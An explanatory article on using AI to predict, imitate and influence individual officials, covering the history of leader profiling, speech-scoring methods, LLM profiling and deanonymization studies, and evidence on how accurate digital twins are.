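# AI Models of Individual Decision-Makers: Prediction, Impersonation and Influence

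## What does it mean to model a decision-maker?

AI models of individual decision-makers are computer systems that use what a particular official, executive or commander has said, written and done to forecast that person's choices or imitate their speech. A decision-maker is someone whose choices carry institutional power, such as a minister, a legislator, a judge, a general or a chief executive. Governments have commissioned psychological portraits of foreign leaders since the Second World War, and political scientists have long scored leaders' speeches for signs of what they believe. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now make it possible to converse with a simulated leader. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) already has a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for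 world leaders* (2025).

A behavioral model is any system that takes information about one person and outputs what that person is likely to say or do. It can be a team of psychiatrists working from files, a statistical formula or a chatbot. The stored information and inferences that the model uses make up the person's profile. To make a prediction, someone or some program must use the profile to draw a conclusion about a choice the person has not yet made.

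### Prediction, imitation and influence

Suppose an energy minister named Anna Keller must vote on Friday on whether to close a nuclear plant. A trader wants to predict her vote, a fraudster wants to impersonate her on the telephone, and a lobbyist wants to influence her to vote the other way.

The fraudster can use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Making one requires recordings of Keller, which are available from television. It doesn't require a model of how she makes decisions, because the fraudster writes the words. If her party has announced that it will vote to close the plant, and she has followed the party on every energy bill so far, the trader can forecast her vote with some confidence without hearing her speak or knowing anything else about her.

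The lobbyist gets little from either. A forecast that Keller will vote to close the plant doesn't show what would change her mind, and if the forecast is close to certain, perhaps nothing the lobbyist could do would change it. The lobbyist wants a conditional forecast, such as that she will switch if the mayor of the plant's town asks her but not if the industry does. That is still a prediction, but a much harder one, because her record contains many votes and very few attempts to persuade her whose results were written down. The lobbyist can also succeed without any model of Keller, since a good argument about winter blackouts may persuade her along with half the cabinet.

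One ability can sometimes aid another. When a call runs past the script, for example, a fraudster imitating Keller has to improvise answers that her colleagues would find in character, and it helps to know something about how she decides. But each ability needs its own test. Researchers test prediction by comparing forecasts recorded in advance with what the person then did. They test imitation by asking listeners or readers to tell the copy from the original, and the result depends on who is judging, since Keller's private secretary is harder to fool than a bank clerk. Influence is the hardest to measure because Keller votes once and nobody can observe what she would have done without the lobbyist's letter. Researchers therefore compare groups of people who did and did not receive a message, but a group result is only indirect evidence about one minister.

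### The person copied and the person deceived

Most impersonation uses an official's face or voice to deceive someone else. When the fraudster calls the ministry's finance office in Keller's voice and orders a payment, Keller is the person modeled, but he makes no decision. The finance clerk is the person deceived. The call's success depends on whether the clerk has the authority to pay, how often the minister phones him, and whether he would dare to call back, and even a perfect behavioral model of Keller would not include these facts.

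Keller could also be the target. A caller imitating the prime minister's voice might press her to change her vote, and the caller could base the script on a profile of her. That would be tailored influence, which means persuasion or deception with content chosen using information about one particular target. A diplomat who studies Keller before a negotiation also models the person he hopes to persuade, but he need not deceive anyone. Convincing fakes of officials are therefore weak evidence that anyone can influence officials.

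### Directing a language model at one person

A language model generates text by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of training text. The easiest way to make it imitate one person is persona prompting, in which the user tells the model whom to act as, by name or by description, without changing the model itself. The answers then draw on whatever the training text contained about that person. It contains a great deal about a president but perhaps only a few hundred news items about Keller, so the model is likely to fill the gaps with what ministers of her party generally say.

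Retrieval narrows those gaps. A search program finds Keller's past statements that bear on the question and adds them to the prompt, so a question about the plant comes with what she told a local paper last month. If she has never spoken on a subject, the search finds nothing useful. Fine-tuning, unlike retrieval, changes the model itself. It continues the training on chosen data, such as ten years of Keller's speeches and letters, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the output resembles them. This method is suited to capturing her phrasing, but it doesn't ensure that the model also picks up her reasons. Builders can combine these techniques. A language model that is given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would is called a digital twin.

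All of this works on text, but officials often don't write their own. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) compared speeches by GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, with those of American leaders and found statistically significant differences in psychological and political vocabulary. These differences show up in word counts, but a listener might not notice them. The paper notes that ghostwriters certainly wrote the real speeches. It also cites earlier research in which Donald Trump's written messages differed significantly from his interviews, press conferences and tweets. A system that learns from an official's speeches may therefore learn the speechwriters' style.

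Any claim that a behavioral model captures an individual also needs a baseline, a simple prediction method that the model must beat. Suppose Keller has voted with her party in 95 of 100 votes. The rule "votes with the party" is then right 95 percent of the time, and a digital twin with the same score has not been shown to capture anything about Keller beyond her party membership. Most of the information about her as an individual is in the five votes she cast against her party. A twin that predicted 93 votes correctly, including four of those five, would score lower than the rule overall but would still contain information about her that the rule lacks.

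### Profiles for governments

In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer completed a classified 249-page study of Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence service. Langer could not examine Hitler, so he worked from written sources and interviews with people who had met him, accumulating more than 11,000 pages of data, according to the CIA museum page *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*. The page credits Langer with accurately predicting that Hitler would commit suicide just before the German surrender.

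Langer's own text is more hedged. The final chapter, reproduced in PHDN's *Hitler's Probable Behavior in the Future*, considers eight possible outcomes, including natural death, flight to a neutral country, death in battle, assassination and insanity. In the CIA's release of the report, Langer calls suicide "the most plausible outcome" but gives no date. He expected a dramatic death scene, perhaps with a fanatic killing Hitler on Hitler's own orders, but Hitler shot himself in a bunker. Langer also thought it a "rather remote" possibility that the military would depose Hitler and sue for peace, yet in July 1944 a group of officers tried to kill him and do roughly that. They failed, and Langer's central forecast came true. However, this is one forecast about one man, and Langer noted that Hitler had frequently threatened suicide. A crude baseline that assumed he would carry out those threats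 would have given the same answer.

The CIA began such work around 1960, looking first at foreign leaders' health. VOA reported that the agency wanted early warning of changes of government and possible points of diplomatic leverage. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post joined the agency in 1965 and founded a unit on the psychology of world leaders. According to the journal article *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, the unit followed Langer's model and its staff included psychiatrists, internists, anthropologists and historians.

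The unit's most celebrated work went to President Jimmy Carter before the Camp David talks between Israel and Egypt in September 1978. In *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit*, Post (1979) described how his team prepared it. The profile of Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, stressed his growing rigidity, and that of Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, stressed his preoccupation with his place in history and the leverage this could give a negotiator. Another paper covered the trouble to expect between Sadat, who abhorred detail, and Begin, who loved legal precision. The analysts had Begin's autobiographical books, which describe his arguments with Soviet jailers over points of Soviet law. They relied on interviews with officials who had dealt with Sadat, and learned that Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, had often got past technical deadlocks by appealing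 to Sadat's long-range goals. This is the conditional knowledge that a lobbyist would want about Keller, and it came from Kissinger's experience of trying to persuade Sadat.

After 13 days with both leaders, Carter said that he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. He found them true to life, but his remark is not a count of correct forecasts, and nobody ran a second summit without the profiles for comparison. At a CIA dinner earlier in 1978, one senior official had argued that the two leaders' personalities were so different that they should never be in the same room. Carter brought both to Camp David and reached an agreement, though he did much of the bargaining with each man separately. Post explained that the special circumstances of the summit had temporarily narrowed the differences, but the same profiles would also have explained a collapse of the talks.

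Post thought that most leadership decisions have several causes, and that personality matters most in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures. A personality profile also could not predict who would hold office. In spring 1977 Carter asked for a study of Shimon Peres, whom most observers expected to become Israel's next prime minister, but Begin won the election while the analysts were still working on the first draft.

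A profile can also influence people other than its subject. In 1993 a CIA file on Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's exiled president, became public. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1993) treated the disclosure as an attempt to damage him, and cited a former CIA officer who considered the file a typical long-distance assessment based on publicly available material. The file described Aristide, but it could change the minds of Americans deciding whether to support him.

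### Scoring speeches from a distance

Portraits of this kind depend on who writes them, so political psychologists looked for a method that would give the same result whoever used it. The most widely used one began with the study of Soviet leaders. Nathan Leites, at the research organization RAND, had studied the beliefs that guided the old Bolsheviks in politics. George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, turned that work into general questions that any political leader must answer. Some concern the nature of politics, such as whether it is harmony or conflict and how much one person can control. Others concern means and ends, such as how to choose goals.

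Later researchers answered the questions by counting verbs, a job that software now does. Dyson and Parent (2017), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, set out the steps. The program finds transitive verbs and notes whether the speaker's own side or somebody else is acting. It then places each verb on a scale from −3 for punishing, through threatening, opposing, supporting and promising, to +3 for rewarding. When Vladimir Putin said "We are using force against the bandits", the entry was self, −3. Three scores matter most:

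- The view of others is the share of cooperative verbs minus the share of hostile verbs, among verbs with others as the actor.
- The preferred strategy is the same subtraction for verbs with the speaker's own side as the actor.
- The sense of control is the number of verbs about one's own side divided by the number of all scored verbs.

If a speech by Keller has 15 verbs about others, nine cooperative and six hostile, her view of others scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If it also has 25 verbs about her own side, 20 cooperative and five hostile, her strategy scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Her sense of control is the share of all the verbs that are about her own side, 25/40, or about 0.63.

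A score like 0.20 is hard to interpret without other leaders' scores for comparison. Dyson and Parent applied the method to 1,057,709 words that Putin spoke on foreign policy up to the end of 2016. His score for view of others was 0.48, the same as the average for eleven mainstream leaders and far above the average of 0.15 for five leaders of "rogue" states. His score for sense of control was 0.34, higher than the average for either group. He was much more hostile on terrorism than on any other topic.

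The choice of comparison group can change how a leader is described. Kesgin and McCormick (2025), in *Introducing the American Women Political Leaders' Operational Codes Dataset*, found that the existing groups consisted almost entirely of men, and built a new one from 52 American women in national politics. Their average sense of control was higher than that of the older groups, so a woman senator whose sense of control seems unusually high compared with the postwar presidents' may be average among her peers. (Researchers in this field call the comparison group a "baseline", meaning a reference point for describing a leader, not a simple forecast that a model must beat.) Leadership trait analysis, the other widely used method, also compares a leader with a group, but it scores traits, such as how far the leader thinks he can control events, instead of beliefs about politics.

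Both methods assume that what leaders say reflects what they think, and that what they think shapes what they do. Dyson and Raleigh (2014), in *Public and private beliefs of political leaders*, tested the first assumption by comparing 330,000 words of Saddam Hussein's public speeches and interviews with 58,000 words from transcripts of his private conversations. According to PsyPost's summary, the two mostly matched. The exceptions concerned Israel and the United States, two of his chief adversaries and the subjects a foreign analyst would have cared about most. In private he thought himself less able to control what Israel did, and spoke of the United States with less hostility and more nuance.

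Other checks test the software's counting. Journal editors are asking for more evidence of validity, and a project at the University at Albany, which hosts a dataset of scores for more than 700 leaders, compares the software's measure of how complex a leader's thinking is with the work of human coders. Agreement with the human coders would show that the program counts properly, but not that its counts can be used to forecast anything.

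In the Putin study, the scores would have given an analyst no warning in early 2014 of Russia's intervention in Ukraine. Putin's average score toward the United States, the European Union and NATO was 0.54 before 2014 and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016, which is as hostile as a rogue leader's, but the drop came after the intervention. Dyson and Parent took this as evidence that Putin was an opportunist without a long-standing plan against the West, which may be right. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, a researcher writing in The Loop compared an earlier profile for 2000 to 2016 with two speeches Putin gave in the week of the attack. Until those speeches, Moscow had repeatedly denied that it would invade. The comparison may help to explain the decision, but the speeches could have given only a few days' warning.

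Dyson and Parent wrote that it "would be hubris" to claim that their profile could guide anyone in moving Putin toward a desired policy. They reasoned that an opportunist's behavior is hard to predict without knowing the exact circumstances he faces, or thinks he faces. They still suggested incentives and punishments that play on his fear of disorder and of losing power. They inferred these from the profile and had no record of anyone having tried them on him.

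## How is a profile of one person built from public material?

Dyson and Parent used only Putin's words on foreign policy and scored them all by one rule. A system built on a language model can use almost anything public about a person, such as interviews, posts, photographs and voting records, and record its findings in plain sentences. It collects the material, links it to the right person, infers what it leaves unstated and stores the result. A model then uses the stored profile to answer questions about the person, or to answer as if it were that person.

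### Collecting and linking

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, automated most of this work with an agent, a language model that can run searches and open web pages on its own. They profiled 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent started from a name and an affiliation. It searched, scored each result for relevance and novelty, opened the promising pages and compared their contents with the facts already in the person's file. It then added new facts, replaced outdated ones and deleted any that the new evidence contradicted. It used gaps in the file to guide its next round of searches.

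The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, collected about 96 facts per person, and human reviewers judged 93 percent of them correct. Human experts doing the same job found about 15 facts per person, all correct. Both took around 20 minutes. The agent processed about 565,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) for each subject, and Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $3. At that error rate, a file of 96 facts contains about seven errors, and its user can't tell which they are without checking. The reviewers looked only at what the agent had found, so the 93 percent figure doesn't measure how much the agent missed. The team chose academics because they leave plentiful, well-organized records, as ministers also do.

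Signed material is easy to link to its author. Anna Keller's speeches carry her name, and the main risk is confusing her with another Anna Keller. Unsigned accounts are harder. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with web search on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The agent had to identify each user from a summary of their posts, with names and other direct identifiers removed. It named 226 (67 percent) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. The success rate is probably lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous, since these users had chosen to link their accounts to their résumés.

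Profiles are also easier to match when a person shares more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them again. When the system was set so that 90 percent of its guesses were right, it matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Naming an author from a single text

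The strongest models can sometimes identify a text's author without looking anything up. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Their largest test used 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorized the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer in 55 percent of cases. When the researchers supplied a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, accuracy on a sample of the reviews rose to 76 percent. Anyone trying to work out which minister wrote an unsigned memo would have a far shorter list of candidates.

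Some of these successes depend on content more than style. In a separate set of published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80 percent of reviewers who cited their own work and 17 percent of those who didn't. Success also depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer, which the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 3 for each conference reviewer. It named the writers of 76 percent of reviews by people it rated 3 and of no reviews by people it rated 0. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, by the journalist Piper, describes how an earlier Claude model named her from 125 words about a television series, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. A senior politician with decades of published writing is therefore easier to identify than a junior aide.

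Rewording offers partial protection. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite private reviews to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. The accuracy of two other tested models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fell from about 41 to about 15 percent.

### Inferring what a person never stated

In 2023 Staab and colleagues drew attention to how much a language model could infer from casual remarks. In one example, repeated by Chen and colleagues, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", mentions the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The hook turn is a traffic maneuver known from Melbourne, 34d is a bra size and the series indicates when the writer was at school, so the writer is probably a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne. A careful human reader could work this out too. As Lermen and colleagues note, Staab's team said that the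 models mainly lower the cost of such work.

Recent systems routinely infer attributes such as age, income and occupation from a person's posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 86.7 percent and 84.6 percent on two collections of posts. Results like these may overstate how well the systems work. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that researchers often test on curated material that contains the relevant clues by design, whereas most of what people post is noise. There is little need to infer such attributes for an official like Keller, because her official biography gives her age, home town and career. An analyst would want to know her temperament and her unstated views.

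Personality is the best-studied case. Psychologists usually describe it with the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and measure each with a questionnaire. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models could recover these scores from what people write. It used Facebook posts by 125 people with known scores, averaging 867 words per person. GPT-4 and three small open models, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each received one person's posts at a time and answered a 60-item questionnaire as that person. The researchers converted the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measured how far these were from the real scores.

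They then checked whether the posts had helped by comparing the results with two baselines. One was a score drawn at random from the spread found in an earlier sample of more than 130,000 internet users. The other was the model's score when it answered the questionnaire without any posts. On openness, with one question per prompt, GPT-4 missed by 0.50 points on average with the posts and 0.58 without them, while the random draw missed by 0.68. Gemma missed by 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without, so it beat the random draw even though the posts had not helped.

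The random draw is also an easy baseline to beat. When scores follow a bell curve, the average error from drawing a score at random is √2 times the error from guessing the population average for everyone, because the drawn score varies as well as the person's. If the 125 people resembled that population, guessing the average for everyone would cut the error by 29 percent. GPT-4 cut it by 26 percent, from 0.68 to 0.50. Di Cursi and colleagues also tested fixed guesses of this kind, and concluded that a low average error does not show that a model has used anything about the individual.

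The models' estimates were less accurate for unusual people. On openness, GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 points for the quarter of people with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. Half the people in the data scored 4.25 or more out of 5, so a model that described nearly everyone as open-minded would produce much the same pattern. On the other traits, the models often rated people with very high or low scores too close to the middle, or were accurate at only one end. GPT-4 on agreeableness was the clearest exception. An individual profile is most useful for unusual people, since a population average already describes the others fairly well.

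More text did not reliably help. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 growing portions of the six longest sets of posts, the error fell in some cases, stayed flat in others and sometimes rose. The test covered only six people and used a model from 2023, and they say that newer models may do better.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got a more favorable result when they had seven commercial models score people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's self-descriptions at least about as well as other people's ratings usually do. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, give the correlation for the stream-of-thought writing as 0.415 and list three other studies of human text with results between 0.37 and 0.53. *Large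 Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) found a correlation of 0.29 for Facebook posts. Wigler and colleagues obtained 0.75 on a different task, using life stories that a language model had written to fit a given personality.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. When predictions correlate with the true values at r, their typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from always guessing the average. At r = 0.4 that is 0.92, so the errors are only 8 percent smaller. An employer could use such a score to sort a thousand job applicants somewhat better than chance, but an analyst would learn very little from it about one minister.

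Training a model on people whose personality scores are known may give better predictions. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 adults, each about 3,000 words long. Prompting a model for scores gave weak and inconsistent results. Fine-tuning a model on four-fifths of the people and testing it on the rest gave a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and known scores for conscientiousness in the better of two runs. That would make its errors about 30 percent smaller than those from guessing the average score for everyone. Openness remained hard to predict. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis. If the groups differed in their average scores, a model could have gained some of its accuracy by recognizing which group a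 person belonged to.

### What speech and video add

Recordings mostly add more text to a profile. Wright's team used video diaries, but the models scored them as text. Short audio diaries gave a similar result for mental health. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a language model's scores correlated at 0.42 with people's own reports of their symptoms, nearly the same as the 0.43 to 0.45 typical of judgments by people who know them. These results may not carry over to ministers on television, who seldom talk about their days and moods as diarists do.

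Tone of voice and facial movement might reveal things about someone's personality that their words don't. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a method that assesses personality from text, audio and video together. A good score on the combined data could come entirely from the words, so to show what the voice or face contributes, researchers would have to run the same test on the transcript alone and compare the results.

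It is also unclear what to check a reading of emotion or intent against. Suppose Keller pauses before answering a question about the nuclear plant. She may be doubtful, tired, or doing what her media trainer taught her. Viewers can label the clip "anxious", and a program can learn to reproduce their labels, but this would show only how she looks to them. Testing a reading of her intent would require a record of what she intended at that moment, and such records rarely exist.

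Photographs are more useful for plain facts. Chen and colleagues' agent copied any legible text in the background of a picture and looked for clues to where it was taken. When the agent used Gemini, 83 percent of the photographs it returned were genuine and showed the right person. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that models given both posts and images inferred private attributes faster and more accurately than people did, though the profiles were synthetic.

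### Storing the profile and giving it to a model

The simplest way to store a person's public material is in a folder of documents. Khan and colleagues turn a person's posts into a graph, a network of items joined by labeled relations. Every item and relation links to the post it came from. Keller's graph might join her name to "early closure" with the relation "opposes" and link to a post she wrote in March. Their system cited supporting evidence for over 98 percent of its predictions. An analyst can use the citation to check the inference, which could still be wrong if, for example, the March post was a joke.

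Political views in the profile also need dates. Replacing old facts with new ones, as Chen's agent does, works well for a job title. But if Keller opposed closing the plant in 2022 and supports it now, overwriting the first entry loses the especially informative fact that she changed her mind.

The last step is to condition a model on the profile, that is, to make its answers depend on the stored material. Suppose Keller has published 3,000 posts of about 40 tokens each, or 120,000 tokens in all. A builder can put every post into the prompt each time, retrieve the 20 posts that best match the question, or fine-tune a model on the whole set. The amounts of text compare as follows, leaving out the questions themselves and counting three passes through the posts for fine-tuning:

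| Method | Training text, once | Prompt text per question | Total for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the prompt | none | 120,000 tokens | 12,000,000 tokens |
| Retrieving 20 posts | none | 800 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
| Fine-tuning | 360,000 tokens | none | 360,000 tokens |

Leading models now accept prompts of 120,000 tokens, although small ones may not. In the Facebook study, Gemma gave invalid answers once the text passed about 3,500 words. Putting every post in the prompt avoids the risk that a search will miss a relevant one. But if only 30 of the posts, or 1 percent, concern nuclear power, a model asked about that subject has to find them among the rest.

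Retrieval supplies 150 times less text per question and leaves a short list of posts that an analyst can read. Its weakness is that the search can miss relevant posts. A query about the plant will find Keller's posts on reactors, but may well miss one about her father losing his job when the local mine closed, which could matter more to her vote.

After fine-tuning, it is hard to trace an answer to a particular post or to remove a post that proves false, and adding new posts requires more training. Zhu and colleagues' success with fine-tuning doesn't apply here either. They trained on hundreds of people whose correct scores they knew, so the model could learn which ways of talking go with which traits. A model trained on Keller's posts learns to continue text as her account would.

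Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, compared ways of preparing the prompt. They built digital twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. With all the available data, a raw list of the person's past questions and answers worked better than a written summary of the person, for all three models they tried. A summary drops detail, and whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter. More past answers improved the twins, but with diminishing returns after the most informative three-quarters. This differs from the Facebook result, perhaps because each survey answer states a view on a definite question, while most posts do not. (How accurate such twins are overall is a matter for the next section.)

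A model may not need a file on a famous person. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum. They then asked the same model who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the right person for 74 of the 166 users whom it both rated as familiar and had recognized from real comments, and for none of the 149 who were neither familiar nor recognized. This shows that the model had usable knowledge of some people's writing, but not that its imitations would fool a human reader.

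### Why officials are different

Officials leave far more material than the people in these studies. Some of it is unusually good, such as votes, appointments and signed orders, which are dated and can be checked. The written record is less reliable, since staff write the speeches and many of the posts. If Keller's staff wrote four in five of her 3,000 posts, she wrote 600 herself, or 24,000 tokens. A model trained on all 3,000 might predict the ministry's next statement well, because the same staff will write it, but still predict poorly what Keller will do in a closed meeting.

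The closest evidence on ghostwritten text comes from journal reviews that AI apparently wrote. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 reviews, and a commercial detector flagged about half as AI-written. Models named the reviewer for only 1 to 4 percent of the flagged reviews, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 28 percent of the rest. The prompt asked for a human author, which may have made the AI-written reviews harder to attribute. A human speechwriter who has worked with a minister for years may also preserve more of what is distinctive about her than a chatbot does. Still, the result suggests that the marks of an individual can largely disappear when another person or an AI drafts the text. A careful profiler would record who probably wrote each item and give more weight to unscripted interviews.

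Even Keller's own words may not reveal what she thinks. When she tells a newspaper that she has an open mind about the plant, she may be reporting her view, reassuring the town or seeking more concessions from her coalition partners in return for her vote. Saddam Hussein, for example, spoke differently about Israel and the United States in private than in public. The studies that infer personality most accurately rely on people talking freely about their lives. Chawota (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that questions written to draw out a particular trait gave more valid scores than generic ones, because the answers contained more relevant information. Journalists don't design their questions to measure a minister's conscientiousness, and ministers practice avoiding those questions.

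The public record contains none of a person's private deliberation. Suppose Keller votes to close the plant and gives safety as her reason. She may believe it, or she may have voted that way only because the finance minister promised her a railway line in exchange. Her posts, speeches and vote would be the same in either case, so no model could tell from the public record which was true, even with ten times as many posts. The difference would show only if the finance minister withdrew the promise.

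## How well do digital twins predict ordinary individuals?

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of digital twins comes from ordinary people, because volunteers will answer hundreds of survey questions to test a model's predictions and ministers won't. Two large projects found that twins predicted people's answers almost as well as people reproduced their own answers when asked again. In a third project, researchers asked volunteers from one of these projects new questions and found that the twins' personal data added very little to the accuracy of their predictions.

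### Two encouraging results

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans who reflected the country's mix of age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer spent two hours asking each of them about their life story and their views on subjects such as race and policing, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. To make each twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

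The twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behavior. They chose the same option as the real person 68.85 percent of the time, while random guessing would have scored 27 percent. When the people answered the questions again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81.25 percent of the time. Normalized accuracy is the twins' score divided by this repeat rate, 68.85/81.25, or 0.85.

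Dividing in this way allows for unstable answers, but the result is easy to misread. A normalized accuracy of 0.85 here means that the twins got 69 percent of the answers right, not 85 percent. Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose a man who is unsure about gun permits answers "favor" eight times in ten, at random. He will match his own earlier answer 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts "favor" will be right 80 percent of the time, which gives a normalized accuracy of 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. Random guessing on the General Social Survey questions scores 0.33, not zero.

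The interviews did add information. Twins that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalized accuracy of 0.71, which was 0.14 lower than that of the interview-based twins. The gap amounts to about 20 correct answers out of 177. Much of the benefit remained after the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, with twins still scoring 0.79. The closest thing in the study to decisions with consequences was a set of five economic games, in which people decided how much real money to keep, share or risk on a stranger's cooperation. In these games, the interview-based twins' errors were not significantly smaller than those of the twins with demographic facts alone.

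Park's team revised *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* in 2026. The new abstract gives normalized accuracies of 83 percent for twins built from interviews, 82 percent for those built from surveys and 86 percent for those built from both. The demographic baseline rose to 74 percent, so the advantage of interviews over demographics alone shrank from 14 points to 9.

The second project is Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. It covers 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions in four rounds. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the dataset has 500 questions for building each twin and 88 for testing it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) that the original twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, were 71.7 percent accurate, or about 87.7 percent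 of the benchmark set by people's own repeated answers. This implies that the volunteers' own consistency was about 82 percent (71.7/0.877), almost the same as in Park's sample.

### The same people, new questions

The original test of Twin-2K-500 had no demographic baseline, so nobody could tell how much of the 71.7 percent came from knowing the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) added one in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same volunteers to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They registered the outcomes and main measures in advance. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 and received all of its human's answers to the original survey, about 128,000 characters of text, before answering the same new questions.

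To score an answer, Peng and colleagues took the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided it by the length of the scale, and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The averages were as follows:

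| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score so well because a near miss gets most of the credit. If someone answers 4 on a seven-point scale, a random guess is off by 1.7 points on average and scores 0.71. Even if the person answers 7, a random guess scores 0.5 on average.

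A perfect twin would score 1, which is 0.371 above the random score. The model covered 0.105 of that distance without knowing anything about the person. The 14 demographic facts, which included party and political ideology, added 0.012. All the other personal data added 0.002, about half of one percent of the distance, and the difference was not statistically significant. No model could probably cover all of the remaining 0.252, since people don't repeat their own answers perfectly. But the personal data's contribution would still be tiny relative to any plausible maximum.

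The new studies looked discouraging because they included baselines, and the twins had not obviously become worse. Their accuracy was 74.8 percent, slightly higher than the 71.7 percent that had looked encouraging, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the questions were different.

Personal data improved the correlation more, raising it from 0.145 to 0.197. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the second pair is in the right order. A correlation of 0.197 is still weak. By the formula used earlier for personality scores, it would make the typical error only 2 percent smaller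 than always guessing the average.

### Five ways the twins were distorted

Peng and colleagues call the first distortion insufficient individuation: the twins were too much alike, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from its human's but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no personal data. The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twin's answer was on average only 0.132 away from that of a twin given just the 14 demographic facts, so adding hundreds of the person's other answers had changed the twin's responses rather little.

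The third, representation bias, means that the twins worked better for some groups than for others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A typical minister's education and income would therefore favour an accurate twin, but a politician's extreme views would not.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more likely than the people they modeled to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. On each topic, these errors run in the same direction, so averaging over many twins would not remove them.

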